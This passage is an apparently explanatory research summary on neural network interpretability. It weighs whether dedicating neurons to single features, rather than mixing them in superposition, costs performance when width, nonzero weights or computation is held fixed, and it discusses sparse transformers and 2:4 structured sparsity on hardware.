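If a network has more useful features than neurons, the theory of superposition predicts that dedicating neurons to single features at a fixed width will reduce performance, because a neuron reserved for one feature is unavailable to the others. The drop in performance from forcing class selectivity is consistent with this, but it could also come from specialising in the wrong features. The other fixed-width experiments are inconclusive because their measures can change without neurons becoming more or less dedicated. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, making neurons more dedicated at a fixed width sometimes raised the loss slightly, sometimes lowered it and often made no difference.

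When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, dedicated neurons don't seem to reduce performance. Spreading the weights over more neurons, which gives a network more room to separate things, improved performance in both studies that tried it. In the transformers, it also made circuits simpler. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable networks must give up dedicated neurons because mixing is inherently better.

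With a fixed amount of computation, dedicating neurons currently reduces performance a lot. Much of this loss comes from hardware, because ordinary chips multiply by zero just as they do by any other number. If a chip could skip all the zeros, the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues would need about a thousandth of the multiplications in their weight matrices. However, Gao and colleagues think networks with irregularly placed zeros are unlikely ever to run as efficiently as dense ones.

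Milder sparsity may be practical, because some Nvidia chips can skip zeros when exactly two of every four weights are zero. Kong and colleagues split eight neurons in this pattern and reached 61.7% accuracy on the 100-class task, compared with 61.9% for an unrestricted random split and 53.9% for the original network. But this pattern sets only half the weights to zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest transformers, and Kong and colleagues didn't measure running time. A developer limited mainly by computation therefore still has a reason to accept mixed neurons, even if a wider network with more dedicated neurons could be just as capable.
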